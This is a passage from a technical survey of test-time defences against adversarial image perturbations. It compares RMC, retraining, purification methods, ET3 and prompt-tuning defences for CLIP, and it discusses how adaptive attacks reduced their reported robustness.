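Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), a defence from 2020, uses labelled data while the model is in use. The defender prepares a set of attacked training images in advance and keeps their correct labels. When a test image $x'$ arrives, RMC finds the $K$ images in this set that are closest to it, written $N(x')$, and fine-tunes the network on them:

$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in N(x')} L(f_\theta(x), y).$$

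The network then classifies $x'$, and its new weights become the starting point for the next image. If most of the neighbours show cats, fine-tuning makes the network better at recognising attacked images of cats. But an attacker can try to move an image of a cat close to the stored images of dogs, whose correct labels would then train the network towards the wrong answer.

Domain-adversarial retraining treats the attacked batch like photographs from an unfamiliar camera. It trains a network from scratch to classify the labelled training images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell from the first network's internal features whether an image came from the training set or the test batch. The first network also learns to make the discriminator fail, so that both sets of images produce similar features. However, this objective doesn't ensure that attacked cats produce features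 similar to those of training cats. The two sets of features could overlap perfectly even if attacked cats matched training dogs and attacked dogs matched training cats.

Adversarial retraining is simpler. After a batch arrives, the defender trains a new network by ordinary adversarial training, with new random initial weights and starting points for the attacks used in training. This randomness is private because the defender draws it after receiving the batch.

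*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* compares all three methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table's last column gives each method's lower accuracy under the two versions of the greedy model space attack (GMSA), which searches for images that fool several simulated versions of the updated model at once.

| Defence | Clean (%) | Static model under AutoAttack (%) | Transferred AutoAttack (%) | Transferred PGD (%) | Fixed point attack (%) | GMSA (%) |
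|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 93.1 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 97.6 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 90.9 | 44.3 | 77.9 | 71.7 | 40.8 | 39.6 |
| Domain-adversarial retraining | 89.6 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 5.5 |
| Adversarial retraining | 88.5 | 45.3 | 72.1 | 59.1 | 58.6 | 54.1 |

With an ordinary network, RMC classified images more accurately after a transferred PGD attack than before it. This may be because the stored images carried perturbations computed against a similar network, so the attacker's perturbation helped RMC find neighbours of the right class. RMC's designers had tested it only against attacks on the original weights or on the weights left over from the previous image. When Chen and colleagues simulated the fine-tuning in their attack, accuracy fell to 8%, even though the attacker could not see the defender's current weights or random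 draws. With an adversarially trained network, RMC raised clean accuracy by 7.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.7.

Domain-adversarial retraining failed only under GMSA. Of the three methods, only adversarial retraining improved on a static network that was already robust. Its lowest accuracy under any attack was 54.12%, compared with 45.29% for the static network. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, retraining raised robust accuracy from 86.61% to 94.27%.

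### What fresh randomness adds

To attack the retrained network, Chen and colleagues trained ten networks of their own, each with different random draws, and searched for perturbations that fooled all ten. They then trained one more network, as the defender would, and many of the perturbed images failed to fool it.

The advantage of private randomness has a simple mathematical form. Let $\xi$ stand for the defender's random draws, and let $s(\delta,\xi)$ be 1 if perturbation $\delta$ fools the resulting network and 0 otherwise. Then

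$$\max_\delta \mathbb{E}_\xi\,[s(\delta,\xi)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\max_\delta s(\delta,\xi)\big].$$

On the left, the attacker chooses one perturbation before the defender draws $\xi$, whereas on the right, the attacker sees the finished network first. Suppose the defender is equally likely to produce any of three networks, each of which can be fooled, but no perturbation fools more than one. An attacker who sees the network always succeeds, while one who must choose beforehand succeeds a third of the time. If one perturbation fools all three, secrecy makes no difference. The benefit of secrecy therefore depends on how much the networks differ in which perturbations fool them.

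In an earlier paper, Chen and colleagues compared this with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. If the defence uses only a few copies and the attacker knows the noise in advance, the attacker can easily find a perturbation that survives it. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues combined adversarial retraining with feature matching, as in domain-adversarial retraining, and raised robust accuracy from 41.06% to 53.53%. Retraining without feature matching later gave nearly the same result, so the matching may have contributed little.

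The comparison with the static model is uneven because the attacks on the static network had full access to its weights, whereas the attacks on the retrained network could only transfer images from other networks. A static network with secret weights would have a similar advantage. To separate the effect of secrecy from that of retraining, an evaluator could train one network, keep it secret, and attack it by transfer from the same group of ten. If it also reached about 54%, the benefit would come from secrecy, and retraining would only replace one secret network with another. This could still help in practice, because an attacker has no time to steal or repeatedly query a network that exists for a single batch.

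*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same research group, supports this reading. The researchers added a loss term that trains the new network to give the same prediction everywhere within the attack budget around each test image. Retraining raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.8% for a static network to 51.6%, with or without this term, so learning from the attacked images added nothing. On MNIST, the term reduced accuracy from 93.5% to 90.0%.

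Palumbo and colleagues obtained a higher figure, 73.9%, by also letting the network reject images close to a decision boundary. Their measure doesn't count rejecting a perturbed image as an error, so it isn't comparable with ordinary robust accuracy. A static adversarially trained network that could also reject images scored 63.4%.

It is unclear whether anyone outside this group has confirmed or broken the retraining result. Palumbo and colleagues quoted the 54.1% figure but did not retest the defence. Evidence from malware detection is discouraging. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that attacks on a classifier still transferred to a copy trained with a different random seed, and that an attacker who trained more copies of the model had an easier task.

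Even if the gain is real, few users would have the computing power for this method. Palumbo and colleagues trained for 40 epochs with ten-step PGD, which takes about eleven forward and backward passes per image in each epoch. Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images therefore takes about 22 million passes. That is 2,200 passes per prediction if the training is shared among 10,000 test images, or about 172,000 if it is shared among a batch of 128.

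### Nine defences under stronger attacks

Defences that correct activations or images need much less computation than retraining, and their designers often reported larger gains. Croce and colleagues attacked nine of them on CIFAR-10. The figures below are for a budget of 8/255, except those for closed-loop control, which use 2/255.

| Defence | What changes | Reported accuracy (%) | Re-measured accuracy (%) | Static model (%) | Running time |
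|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | Activations | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | Activations | 50 (34.5 when reproduced) | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Hedge Defense | Image | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | Image | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification (SOAP) | Image | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Manifold transformation | Image | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
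| AID-Purifier | Image | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | Image | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Score-based purification | Image | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

Every defence did worse than its designers had reported. Five were applied to static models that were already robust, and none of these improved robust accuracy. Four lowered it by between 1.0 and 5.5 points, and anti-adversaries left it unchanged. The other four defences raised robust accuracy, but their static models had almost no robustness to begin with.

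Score-based purification made the largest gain. It adds noise to ten copies of the image, uses a separate network to remove noise from each copy in ten steps, and averages the classifier's predictions. Its designers had attacked it with BPDA, using the identity as the substitute. Every operation in the defence is differentiable, so Croce and colleagues used the true gradients, averaged over 200 random draws, and reduced its accuracy from 69.7% to 33.7%. A small adversarially trained network reaches about 50% with one forward pass.

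Croce and colleagues called the results disappointing but still thought that adaptive defences could lead to significant gains. Their study doesn't rule that out, since the failure of nine defences is little evidence about untried update rules. But it does make reported gains over a robust static model hard to believe unless the defence has been tested against an attack designed for it.

### Correcting the activations

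Closed-loop control assumes that a perturbation distorts the activations more at each successive layer. Before deployment, the defender records the activations for ordinary images and uses principal component analysis, or a small autoencoder, to find the patterns they usually follow. During use, the defence adds an offset $u_i$ to the activations at each layer $i$ and adjusts all the offsets by gradient descent to minimise a reconstruction error, which is the distance between the activations and their closest match among the usual patterns.

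Suppose a layer has two features, and on ordinary images the second is always twice the first, as in (1, 2) or (2, 4). If an attack produces (2, 3), the closest point that fits the pattern is (1.6, 3.2), so the defence adds offsets of −0.4 and 0.2. But if the attack moves the features from (1, 2) to (2, 4), the result still fits the pattern, so the reconstruction error is zero and the defence changes nothing. Because the objective penalises unusual activations, an attacker can look for incorrect activations that fit the pattern.

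The designers argued that nobody could attack the defence directly, because the attacker would have to drive every offset to zero and differentiate through the whole optimisation. Croce and colleagues found that neither was necessary. An image can fool the network while the offsets are large, and treating the final offsets as constants gives a good enough gradient. With this gradient, 20-step PGD alone reduced the accuracy of their reproduction from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD reduced it further. Croce and colleagues had to train their own network and search for some undocumented settings, so the designers' version might have done slightly better, but probably not by enough to matter.

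The stable neural ODE works without gradient descent during use. It passes the network's features $z$ through an ordinary differential equation before the final classification layers:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z), \qquad z(0) = \text{features of the image}.$$

A numerical solver integrates the equation to $t = 5$, and the last layers classify $z(5)$. The equation is trained so that features settle at stable equilibrium points. For example, the equation $dz/dt = -(z-2)$ has an equilibrium at 2. A perturbation that moves a feature from 2 to 2.5 shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.003 by $t = 5$.

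A classifier needs at least two stable equilibria, however, and an attacker can push a feature from one to the other. The equation $dz/dt = z - z^3$ has stable equilibria at 1 and −1. Features that start at 0.1 and −0.1 end up at 0.998 and −0.998. If the attack can move the starting value across zero, the feature moves towards the wrong equilibrium and the error looks like a clear decision.

This defence had looked robust against transferred AutoAttack images because most of them were unaltered. At an l2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy under transferred APGD was 58.2%, compared with 59.1% for the static model. With a larger network, its designers reported an improvement from 66.56% to 71.28%, but Croce and colleagues measured 64.20%. In these tests, the defence doubled the running time and slightly reduced accuracy.

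### Altering the image

#### Raising confidence in the current label

Anti-adversaries is a defence that finds the class $\hat y$ the static model already predicts and alters the image to make that prediction more confident. It takes two gradient steps to lower the cross-entropy loss for $\hat y$, which is $-\log p_{\hat y}$. For a small step $z = \eta\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}$, the result is

$$\log p_{\hat y}(x'+z) \approx \log p_{\hat y}(x') + \eta\,\|\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x')\|^2 .$$

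The last term can't be negative, so the probability of the current label doesn't fall. If that probability is above one half, it stays there, and no other class can overtake it. With two classes, this applies to every image. With more classes, the leading label can have less than half the probability, and another class could in principle gain faster and overtake it, as in the three-class entropy example. Croce and colleagues saw the prediction change only rarely, and the changes disappeared when they reduced the step size.

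The decision boundary therefore stays where it was. If the static model classifies an attacked image of a cat as a dog, the defended model does too, with more confidence. Every adversarial example for the static model also fools the defended model, so the defence can't add any real robustness.

The defence does make adversarial examples harder for some attacks to find. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the true class's score has size $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives that class. If the defence raises this probability from 70% to 99.99%, the gradient's size falls from 0.3 to 0.0001, and rounding errors can hide a gradient that small. Attacks that rely on small differences in the scores have the same difficulty, but RayS and transferred attacks avoid it. Transferred APGD images reduced both models' accuracy to 63.7%, a little below the figure from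 RayS. The designers had noted that transferred attacks would get around the defence. Their own decision-based test gave 86% for both models, close to the clean accuracy of 88%, which suggests that their attack was too weak.

#### Attacking every class at once

Hedge Defense changes the image to raise the cross-entropy loss summed over all $K$ classes. Its designers expected misclassified images to respond more strongly to this than correctly classified ones, so that the defence would mainly disturb wrong predictions. The objective and its derivative with respect to the score of class $j$ are

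$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial s_j}\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\Big) = K p_j - 1 .$$

With ten classes, the derivative is 6 for a class at 70%, 1 for a class at 20%, and −0.9 for a class at 1%. A step taken directly on the scores would therefore raise the leading class most, much as minimising entropy does. Any correction must come from the way classes depend on the same pixels, from the random starting point, or from the size of the steps. The defence takes 20 large steps, each of which can change a colour value by 4/255, half the attacker's budget.

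Attacks transferred from the static model were enough to reveal Dent's weakness, but not Hedge Defense's. The static Carmon model's accuracy was 59.2%, while the defended model's accuracy on the transferred images was 65.5%. Croce and colleagues then attacked a five-step version of the defence and tested the resulting images on the full version. When they counted an image as broken if either attack succeeded, accuracy fell to 59.2%, the same as the static model's. On a smaller network, the defence appeared to raise accuracy from 45.0% to 54.1%, but the same test reduced it to 45.2%.

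#### Purifying with a self-supervised task

SOAP, the self-supervised purifier that REAL later extended, lowers a loss that measures whether the network treats two transformed copies of an image alike:

$$A(z) = \|f(a_1(z)) - f(a_2(z))\|_2 ,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the transformations. A perturbation tuned to one exact arrangement of pixels may affect the copies differently, and removing that disagreement may weaken it. But the loss is also zero if the network confidently calls both copies a dog when the image shows a cat.

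SOAP's published accuracy of 51.02% was measured against the fast gradient sign method. That attack often did more damage than PGD in the designers' tests, a sign that their PGD attack wasn't working. Much of SOAP's running time comes from repetition. It runs five steps for each of eleven limits on how far the image may change and keeps the result with the lowest loss.

Contrastive purification uses a similar task but also compares the image with other images, and it takes 40 steps. The released code draws the comparison images from the attacked batch. Croce and colleagues measured 63.9% accuracy under transferred attacks and 58.4% under an attack on the full defence, compared with 59.4% for the static model. When they fixed the random seed, accuracy fell to 56.4%, so randomness accounted for about two points of the 58.4%. They had to reduce the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit it on one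 graphics processor. This may have weakened the defence, although the smaller version matched the published results under transferred attacks.

AID-Purifier trains a discriminator to recognise attacked images, then changes each image until the discriminator classifies it as clean. It lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. The static SVHN model was unusually weak, as Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can exceed 40% on that dataset.

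### Lowering the energy of an image

A more recent defence did keep a small gain over a robust static model in a defence-aware test. Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense*, alter the image to lower its energy, which they define from the class scores $f_k$ as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k \exp(f_k(x)).$$

The method, ET3, takes a few gradient steps and keeps the total change within a chosen l2 distance. It needs no additional training or second network. The reasoning is that a classifier, especially an adversarially trained one, tends to assign low energy to images like those it was trained on.

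Energy contains information that entropy discards. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.41. Adding 1 to every score lowers the energy to −3.41 but leaves the probabilities and the entropy unchanged. This matters most with two classes, where a small step that lowers entropy can never change the prediction, but a step that lowers energy can, because it may raise both scores and raise the lower one by more.

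#### What the theorem covers

Mirza and colleagues prove that one step of ET3 gives the correct class under certain conditions. The classifier has two classes, and its scores are linear functions of the image within the distance $\epsilon$ that the defence may move it. Let $p_y$ and $p_w$ be the probabilities of the true and wrong classes, and let $g_y$ and $g_w$ be the gradients of their scores with respect to the image. The defence adds $z = \alpha(p_y g_y + p_w g_w)$, so the true class's lead changes by

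$$\alpha\big(p_y\|g_y\|^2 - p_w\|g_w\|^2 + (p_w-p_y)\,g_y^\top g_w\big).$$

Suppose the true class has probability 30% and the wrong class 70%, so the true class trails by 0.85. If the gradients are perpendicular, with length 3 for the true class and 1 for the wrong class, the change in the true class's lead is $\alpha(2.7 - 0.7) = 2\alpha$. A step with $\alpha = 0.5$ adds 1.0 to the lead and corrects the prediction. If both gradients have length 1, the change is $-0.4\alpha$, so the defence strengthens the wrong answer.

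The theorem has to hold whatever the angle between the gradients, so its condition is stricter. With $r$ for the true class's lead, which is negative for a misclassified image, it requires $\epsilon > -2r/\|g_y\|$ and

$$p_y\|g_y\| > C\,p_w\|g_w\|, \qquad C > \max\left\{\frac{e^{|r|}\,\epsilon\|g_y\|}{\epsilon\|g_y\| + 2r},\; 1\right\}.$$

For a misclassified image, $p_w/p_y$ equals $e^{|r|}$, so the true class's gradient must be more than $e^{2|r|}$ times as long as the wrong class's. If the wrong class has a probability of 73% ($|r| = 1$), the ratio of gradient lengths must exceed 7.4. At 95% ($|r| = 3$), it must exceed about 400. The guarantee's condition is therefore much easier to meet for less confident errors than for the confident ones that PGD produces.

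Mirza and colleagues checked the gradients of an adversarially trained network on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and their attacked versions. In many cases the true class had the longer gradient after weighting by probability, and a higher ratio went with a larger lead after the defence. They also construct a small network that meets the theorem's conditions with high probability. For an ordinary network, though, the theorem doesn't certify any particular prediction, because checking its condition requires the true label. An attacker can also search for images that violate the condition.

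#### How it fared

Mirza and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255. They ran targeted APGD on the static model and transferred the resulting images to the defence, then ran the same attack on the full defence with an approximate gradient. They counted an image as robust only if both attacks failed. The defence's accuracy was 37.70%, compared with 34.96% for the static model under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy fell from 64.02% to 63.12% with the defence.

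The gain appeared about four times as large against an attacker unaware of the defence. For that setting, the supplement to *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense* reports an increase from 35.40% to 46.20% for the ResNet-50 and gains of about six to seven points for four larger networks. Mirza and colleagues ran the defence-aware attack only on the ResNet-50 because the attack requires so much computation.

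The remaining 2.7-point gain is encouraging but uncertain. The test used 1,000 images, which gives the defended accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points. On the sample in the supplement, the static model reached 35.2% under AutoAttack, which would reduce the gain to 2.5 points. The evaluation also left out Square Attack, RayS and any attack that uses the exact gradient through the updates. Mirza and colleagues avoided the exact gradient because it was unstable and needed too much memory.

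By their comparison, an earlier method, *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), improved the same ResNet-50 by 0.52 points. But that figure is the worst case over nine attacks, while ET3 was tested against two, so the difference between the methods may be smaller than it looks.

ET3 also depends on the robustness of the underlying network. The supplement reports tests at 4/255 on LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. With an ordinary image encoder, LLaVA's average score across four datasets was 0.9 without the defence. ET3 raised it to 16.7 when the attacker was unaware of the defence, but only to 4.5 when the attack took it into account. With one of the adversarially trained encoders, the corresponding scores were 19.7, 30.9 and 28.6, so most of the gain remained under the defence-aware attack. One step added 2.3% to LLaVA's running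 time and two steps added 7.7%. These increases are small partly because ET3 runs only the image encoder, while most of LLaVA's computation is in the language model. In an ordinary classifier, the relative increase would be larger because each step adds a forward and a backward pass through the whole network.

For classification, a better static network can bring a much larger improvement. In the supplement's tests, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, a larger and more recent convolutional network, reached 55.0% accuracy under AutoAttack without any test-time defence, almost 20 points more than the ResNet-50.

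## Tuning prompts to defend vision-language models

A more robust static network is harder to obtain when the network is CLIP, a model that links images and text and is used in many applications without further training. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary CLIP with three adversarially fine-tuned versions on 12 datasets. Ordinary CLIP classified 66.5% of clean images correctly, while the fine-tuned versions classified 43.2 to 54.4% correctly. Most test-time defences for CLIP leave its weights unchanged, and several change the text that describes the classes.

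### CLIP and test-time prompt tuning

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on a very large collection of captioned images, so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, called features. To sort photographs into new classes, a user writes a short prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose text feature is most similar to the image feature. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

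If $f$ is the image feature and $g_c$ the text feature for class $c$, the class probabilities are

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(\cos(f,g_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f,g_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is usually 0.01. Dividing by such a small number magnifies small differences. With two classes, similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and similarities of 0.25 and 0.21 give 98% and 2%. An attacker can therefore produce a confident error by moving the image feature a short way. In Malik and colleagues' tests, CLIP's accuracy fell to 3.4% at a budget of 1/255 and to less than 0.1% at 4/255.

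Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Shu and colleagues introduced in 2022, adapts the prompt to each image. It treats the words "a photo of a" as four vectors of numbers that gradient descent can change, and leaves the class name as it is:

```
For each test image
  reset the prompt to "a photo of a"
  make 63 randomly transformed copies; with the original, this gives 64 views
  run the image encoder on every view
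  keep the views with the lowest prediction entropy
  average the predictions for those views
  take one gradient step on the prompt to lower the entropy of the average
  classify the original image with the new prompt
```

The update changes the text features, and with them the boundaries between classes, but leaves the image features fixed. The prompt returns to its starting values for each image, so one user's image can't affect the prediction for another's.

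### Splitting the entropy of an average

TPT minimises the entropy of the average prediction, or marginal entropy. In *R-TPT*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) argued that this objective backfires on attacked images, and they located the problem by splitting it into two parts. Let $p^b$ be the prediction for view $b$, and $\bar p$ the average over $B$ views. Writing one copy of $\bar p$ as an average gives

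$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\sum_c p^b_c \log \bar p_c .$$

Adding and subtracting $\log p^b_c$ inside the sum then gives

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b H(p^b) \;+\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \mathrm{KL}(p^b \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The first part is the mean pointwise entropy, which is low when each view's prediction is confident. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each view's prediction and the average, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they differ. Lowering marginal entropy therefore makes the predictions more confident and more similar across views.

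Suppose there are two classes and the attacker wants the first. The attacked image gets probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. A cropped copy, in which the perturbation has lost much of its effect, gets 0.3 and 0.7, which is a correct prediction. The two predictions average to 0.64 and 0.36, with an entropy of 0.653. The entropies of the two views are 0.098 and 0.611, with a mean of 0.354. Their divergences from the average are 0.360 and 0.238, with a mean of 0.299. The mean entropy and mean divergence add up to the entropy of the average, 0.354 + 0.299 = 0.653.

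The average prediction across the views favours the wrong class, so making the views agree pushes the cropped copy towards that class. For a step of size 1 taken directly on the class scores, lowering the marginal entropy raises the cropped copy's score for the wrong class by 0.060 and lowers its score for the right class by the same amount. Lowering the pointwise entropy has the opposite effect, reducing the wrong class's score by 0.089.

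In practice, the views share a prompt. If a change to the prompt adds the same amount to the wrong class's score in both views, their gradients add up. Minimising marginal entropy then raises that score, with a combined gradient of magnitude 0.066. Under pointwise entropy, the attacked view's gradient would raise the score with magnitude 0.038, but the cropped copy's would lower it with magnitude 0.089, so the combined update favours the right class.

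R-TPT keeps only the pointwise entropy term, and the result depends on the probabilities each view assigns. If the cropped copy gives the right class a probability of only 55%, its pull drops to 0.025 and the attacked view outweighs it. If the copy favours the wrong class, both views pull towards that class. A more confident attack, however, has less influence, as it does in a mixed batch. Minimising pointwise entropy helps when the transformed copies already clearly favour the right class, but then averaging their predictions might have been enough.

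After the update, R-TPT also averages the predictions for all 64 views, giving more weight to views whose image features lie close to those of their nearest neighbours. The attacked original tends to lie apart from its transformed copies, so its weight is close to zero.

### How much the update adds

Sheng and colleagues tested R-TPT on eight datasets, including pets, cars, textures and satellite images, using a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The attack was seven-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. Their results, together with those for partial versions of the method, separate the contribution of the update from that of the averaging:

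| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.2 | 2.4 |
| TPT | 55.2 | 3.6 |
| Plain averaging of views | 50.6 | 41.3 |
| Plain averaging and prompt update | 53.3 | 44.3 |
| Weighted averaging | 51.6 | 44.3 |
| R-TPT (weighted averaging and prompt update) | 53.7 | 45.8 |

Plain averaging, which involves no adaptation, accounts for 38.9 of the 43.4 points that R-TPT gains over CLIP. The prompt update adds 3.0 points to plain averaging and 1.5 to weighted averaging. It also raises clean accuracy by 2.7 and 2.1 points respectively, which makes up for the loss caused by averaging. On ImageNet and four variants of it, the update adds 4.7 points of robust accuracy to plain averaging and 2.0 to weighted averaging.

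It is still unclear whether minimising pointwise entropy works better than minimising marginal entropy. In Sheng and colleagues' ablation, the row for entropy minimisation without averaging has exactly the same figures as TPT, which minimises marginal entropy. The ablation therefore does not compare the two objectives under the same conditions.

The results for one of the eight datasets, aircraft photographs, also look wrong, because every method's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy, including CLIP's at 15.7%. Without that dataset, the averages would be about 0.5% for CLIP, 1.7% for TPT, 44.8% for plain averaging and 49.9% for R-TPT. The ranking would stay the same, but CLIP on its own would have almost no robustness.

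Later comparisons disagree about whether R-TPT beats plain averaging. In *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared them on the same eight datasets with two CLIP vision transformers. Plain averaging reached 51.6% on the more accurate model and 48.3% on the other, slightly ahead of R-TPT's 50.5% and 47.9%. In *SS-TPT*, Kim and Um (2026) gave both methods only 15 transformed views, and R-TPT did clearly better, reaching 40.4% on ten datasets against 34.2% for plain averaging. R-TPT's update and weighting may matter more when there are fewer views to average.

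#### What the attacker knew

Sheng and colleagues computed their attacks on CLIP before adaptation. They argued that this is realistic because attackers work from open models and don't know which algorithm a particular service runs. This setup also makes the attacks much easier for R-TPT to defend against. The attacker tuned each perturbation to one exact arrangement of pixels and one fixed prompt, and the defence then cropped, mixed and shifted the pixels. An attacker who expects this can use expectation over transformation to look for a perturbation that still works on most of the random views. The 45.8% is therefore an upper bound, since the attack didn't take the defence into account.

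The same shortcut seems to have affected a comparison with adversarial fine-tuning in the R-TPT supplement. In that comparison, TeCoA, a fine-tuned CLIP, has a robust accuracy of 32.2% at 4/255, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 33.4%. In the main results, the same model has the same clean accuracy but a robust accuracy of only 13.1%. The supplement's figure is probably higher because its attack images came from ordinary CLIP and transferred badly to TeCoA. Adding R-TPT to TeCoA raised the 13.1% to 21.7%, but plain averaging alone raised it to 19.8%.

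### Fewer views, chosen more carefully

Processing 64 views takes time. Kim and Um measured the methods one image at a time on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor, using Caltech101, a set of photographs of about 100 kinds of object:

| Method | Transformed views | Seconds per image | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 0.43 | 5.2 |
| TPT | 63 | 1.45 | 7.0 |
| Plain averaging | 63 | 1.38 | 74.8 |
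| R-TPT | 63 | 1.67 | 79.8 |
| SS-TPT | 15 | 0.74 | 81.0 |

R-TPT takes 3.9 times as long as CLIP. Making and processing the views adds 0.95 seconds to CLIP's 0.43, and the prompt update and weighting add another 0.29. The ratio probably understates the extra computation, because an A100 can run a ResNet-50 on one image in a few milliseconds, so most of CLIP's time must be fixed overhead. Such timings also depend heavily on the set-up. Sheng and colleagues reported 0.58 seconds per image for R-TPT with 64 views on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

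Using fewer views saves time but reduces robustness by varying amounts. In Kim and Um's tests, cutting R-TPT from 63 transformed views to 15 lowered its accuracy on Caltech101 from 79.8% to 69.3%. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, which used a different image encoder and a dataset of human actions, going from 64 views to 16 lowered accuracy by only one point, from 41.0% to 40.0%.

SS-TPT scores the quality of each view so that it needs fewer views. A view has high *stability* if a slight rotation, blur or colour change barely alters its prediction, and high *suitability* if its image feature lies close to those of the other views. SS-TPT rescales both scores to between 0 and 1, combines them in a 60:40 ratio, and turns the result into weights $w_i$ with a softmax. With the published settings, the best possible view gets about 55 times the weight of the worst.

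Sheng and colleagues had dropped the agreement term because it pulls good views towards a bad average. Kim and Um brought it back with a better target. Each view $i$ now moves towards a weighted average of the other views,

$$\hat p^{(-i)} = \frac{\sum_{j\ne i} w_j\,p^j}{\sum_{j\ne i} w_j},$$

and the prompt update lowers the mean pointwise entropy plus the mean of $\mathrm{KL}(p^i \,\|\, \hat p^{(-i)})$.

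The earlier example can be extended with a third view that gives the wrong class a probability of 0.2 and the correct class 0.8. With equal weights, the target for the 0.3/0.7 view is the average of the other two, which gives the wrong class 59%. If the attacked view instead gets the worst possible score and the others the best, the target gives the wrong class only 21%, so making the views agree moves the 0.3/0.7 view towards the correct class.

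Kim and Um also tried using the single most confident view as the target, which gave the worst result of the six options they compared. This fits the evidence that low entropy is a poor indicator of which predictions to trust under attack.

With 15 transformed views, SS-TPT reached 46.8% robust accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 40.4% for R-TPT. As with R-TPT, the way it combines views matters more than the update objective. In Kim and Um's ablation, weighting the final predictions added between four and five points, while the guided agreement term added a little over one. With a single transformed view, SS-TPT reached 25.8%, compared with 10.1% for R-TPT and 3.2% for plain averaging.

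#### A test that took the defence into account

Unlike Sheng and colleagues, Kim and Um also ran an attack that differentiates through their whole defence. The attack treated transformations with no gradient as the identity and averaged over ten random draws at each step. SS-TPT's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 69.3% on Caltech101 and from 34.6% to 22.1% on a texture dataset.

Those figures are more informative than the headline results, but they are probably still too high. The attack took only seven steps at 1/255, and attacks that optimise through random views usually need many more. Kim and Um also tested two other defences on the same images. Plain averaging scored 66.9% and 20.0%, and R-TPT scored 66.2% and 18.9%, both lower than SS-TPT on both datasets. An attack designed against SS-TPT should normally damage SS-TPT the most, so this one may not have converged.

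Kim and Um acknowledge that several corrupted views could receive high scores if they resembled one another and gave consistent predictions. They describe this as a rare edge case, but it would be an obvious goal for an attacker who knows how SS-TPT scores views.

### Statistics, expert prompts and optimal transport

Other defences use more than entropy to update the prompt. TAPT, from 2025, updates it to make the predictions for several views of an image confident, as TPT does, and also to bring the averages and variances of the image encoder's internal features closer to two stored sets. One set was computed in advance from clean ImageNet photographs and the other from attacked ones. This resembles Tent's correction of batch statistics, except that TAPT changes the prompt to match stored values.

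TAPT usually starts from a prompt that has already gone through adversarial training. When Kim and Um tested it without this training, its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 11.4% on a CLIP vision transformer, compared with 39.1% for R-TPT and 41.1% for SS-TPT. Much of TAPT's published robustness may therefore come from that training.

*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to TAPT, replaces the single prompt with a bank of "expert" prompts. A small network mixes these prompts differently for each image, and extra loss terms keep the experts distinct and in regular use. Its reported accuracy under AutoAttack is 54.1% with one vision transformer and 49.1% with another. TAME also starts from adversarially trained prompts, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of methods that need no training.

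Zhu and colleagues' own method, RITA, which appeared in July 2026, treats the views of an image as a cloud of points and gives each class a cloud of several text features. It predicts the class whose cloud is closest to the image's by optimal transport distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. On the two vision transformers, RITA reached 52.7% and 49.7% at 1/255, which is 1.1 and 1.4 points better than plain averaging in the same tests. It took 1.76 seconds per image, slightly longer than R-TPT.

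Part of this small gain may come from the extra information RITA uses, which includes class descriptions written by a language model and confident image features stored from earlier test images to help classify later ones. Storing features also creates a weakness that TPT and R-TPT avoid. RITA preferentially stores features from low-entropy views, and PGD produces low-entropy errors, so an attacker could try to fill the store with mislabelled features and harm other users' predictions.

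### Counterattacks on the image

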